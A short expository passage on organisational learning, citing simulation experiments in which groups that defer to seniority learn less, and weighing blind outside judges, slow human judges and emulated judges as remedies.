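Outside judges can help when an entrenched group judges new ideas by its own standards or by the reputation of the person proposing them. In another of Rodan's experiments, the organisation sometimes learned from its longest-serving members instead of its best-informed ones. The more it relied on seniority, the less it learned, and groups that used only seniority could not learn at all. Judges who did not know the name or rank of the person proposing an idea could prevent this reliance on seniority, but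 the group's members would keep their habits and the paradigm they first learned, and might go on producing the same kinds of ideas.

Human judges would also be too slow, since a fast group would wait years of its own time for each assessment. Emulated judges could keep up, but they would probably overlook the same mistakes as the group unless they had a different education. On conceptual questions that no experiment can settle, even well-chosen judges could offer only another informed opinion, whereas March's program has access to the truth.
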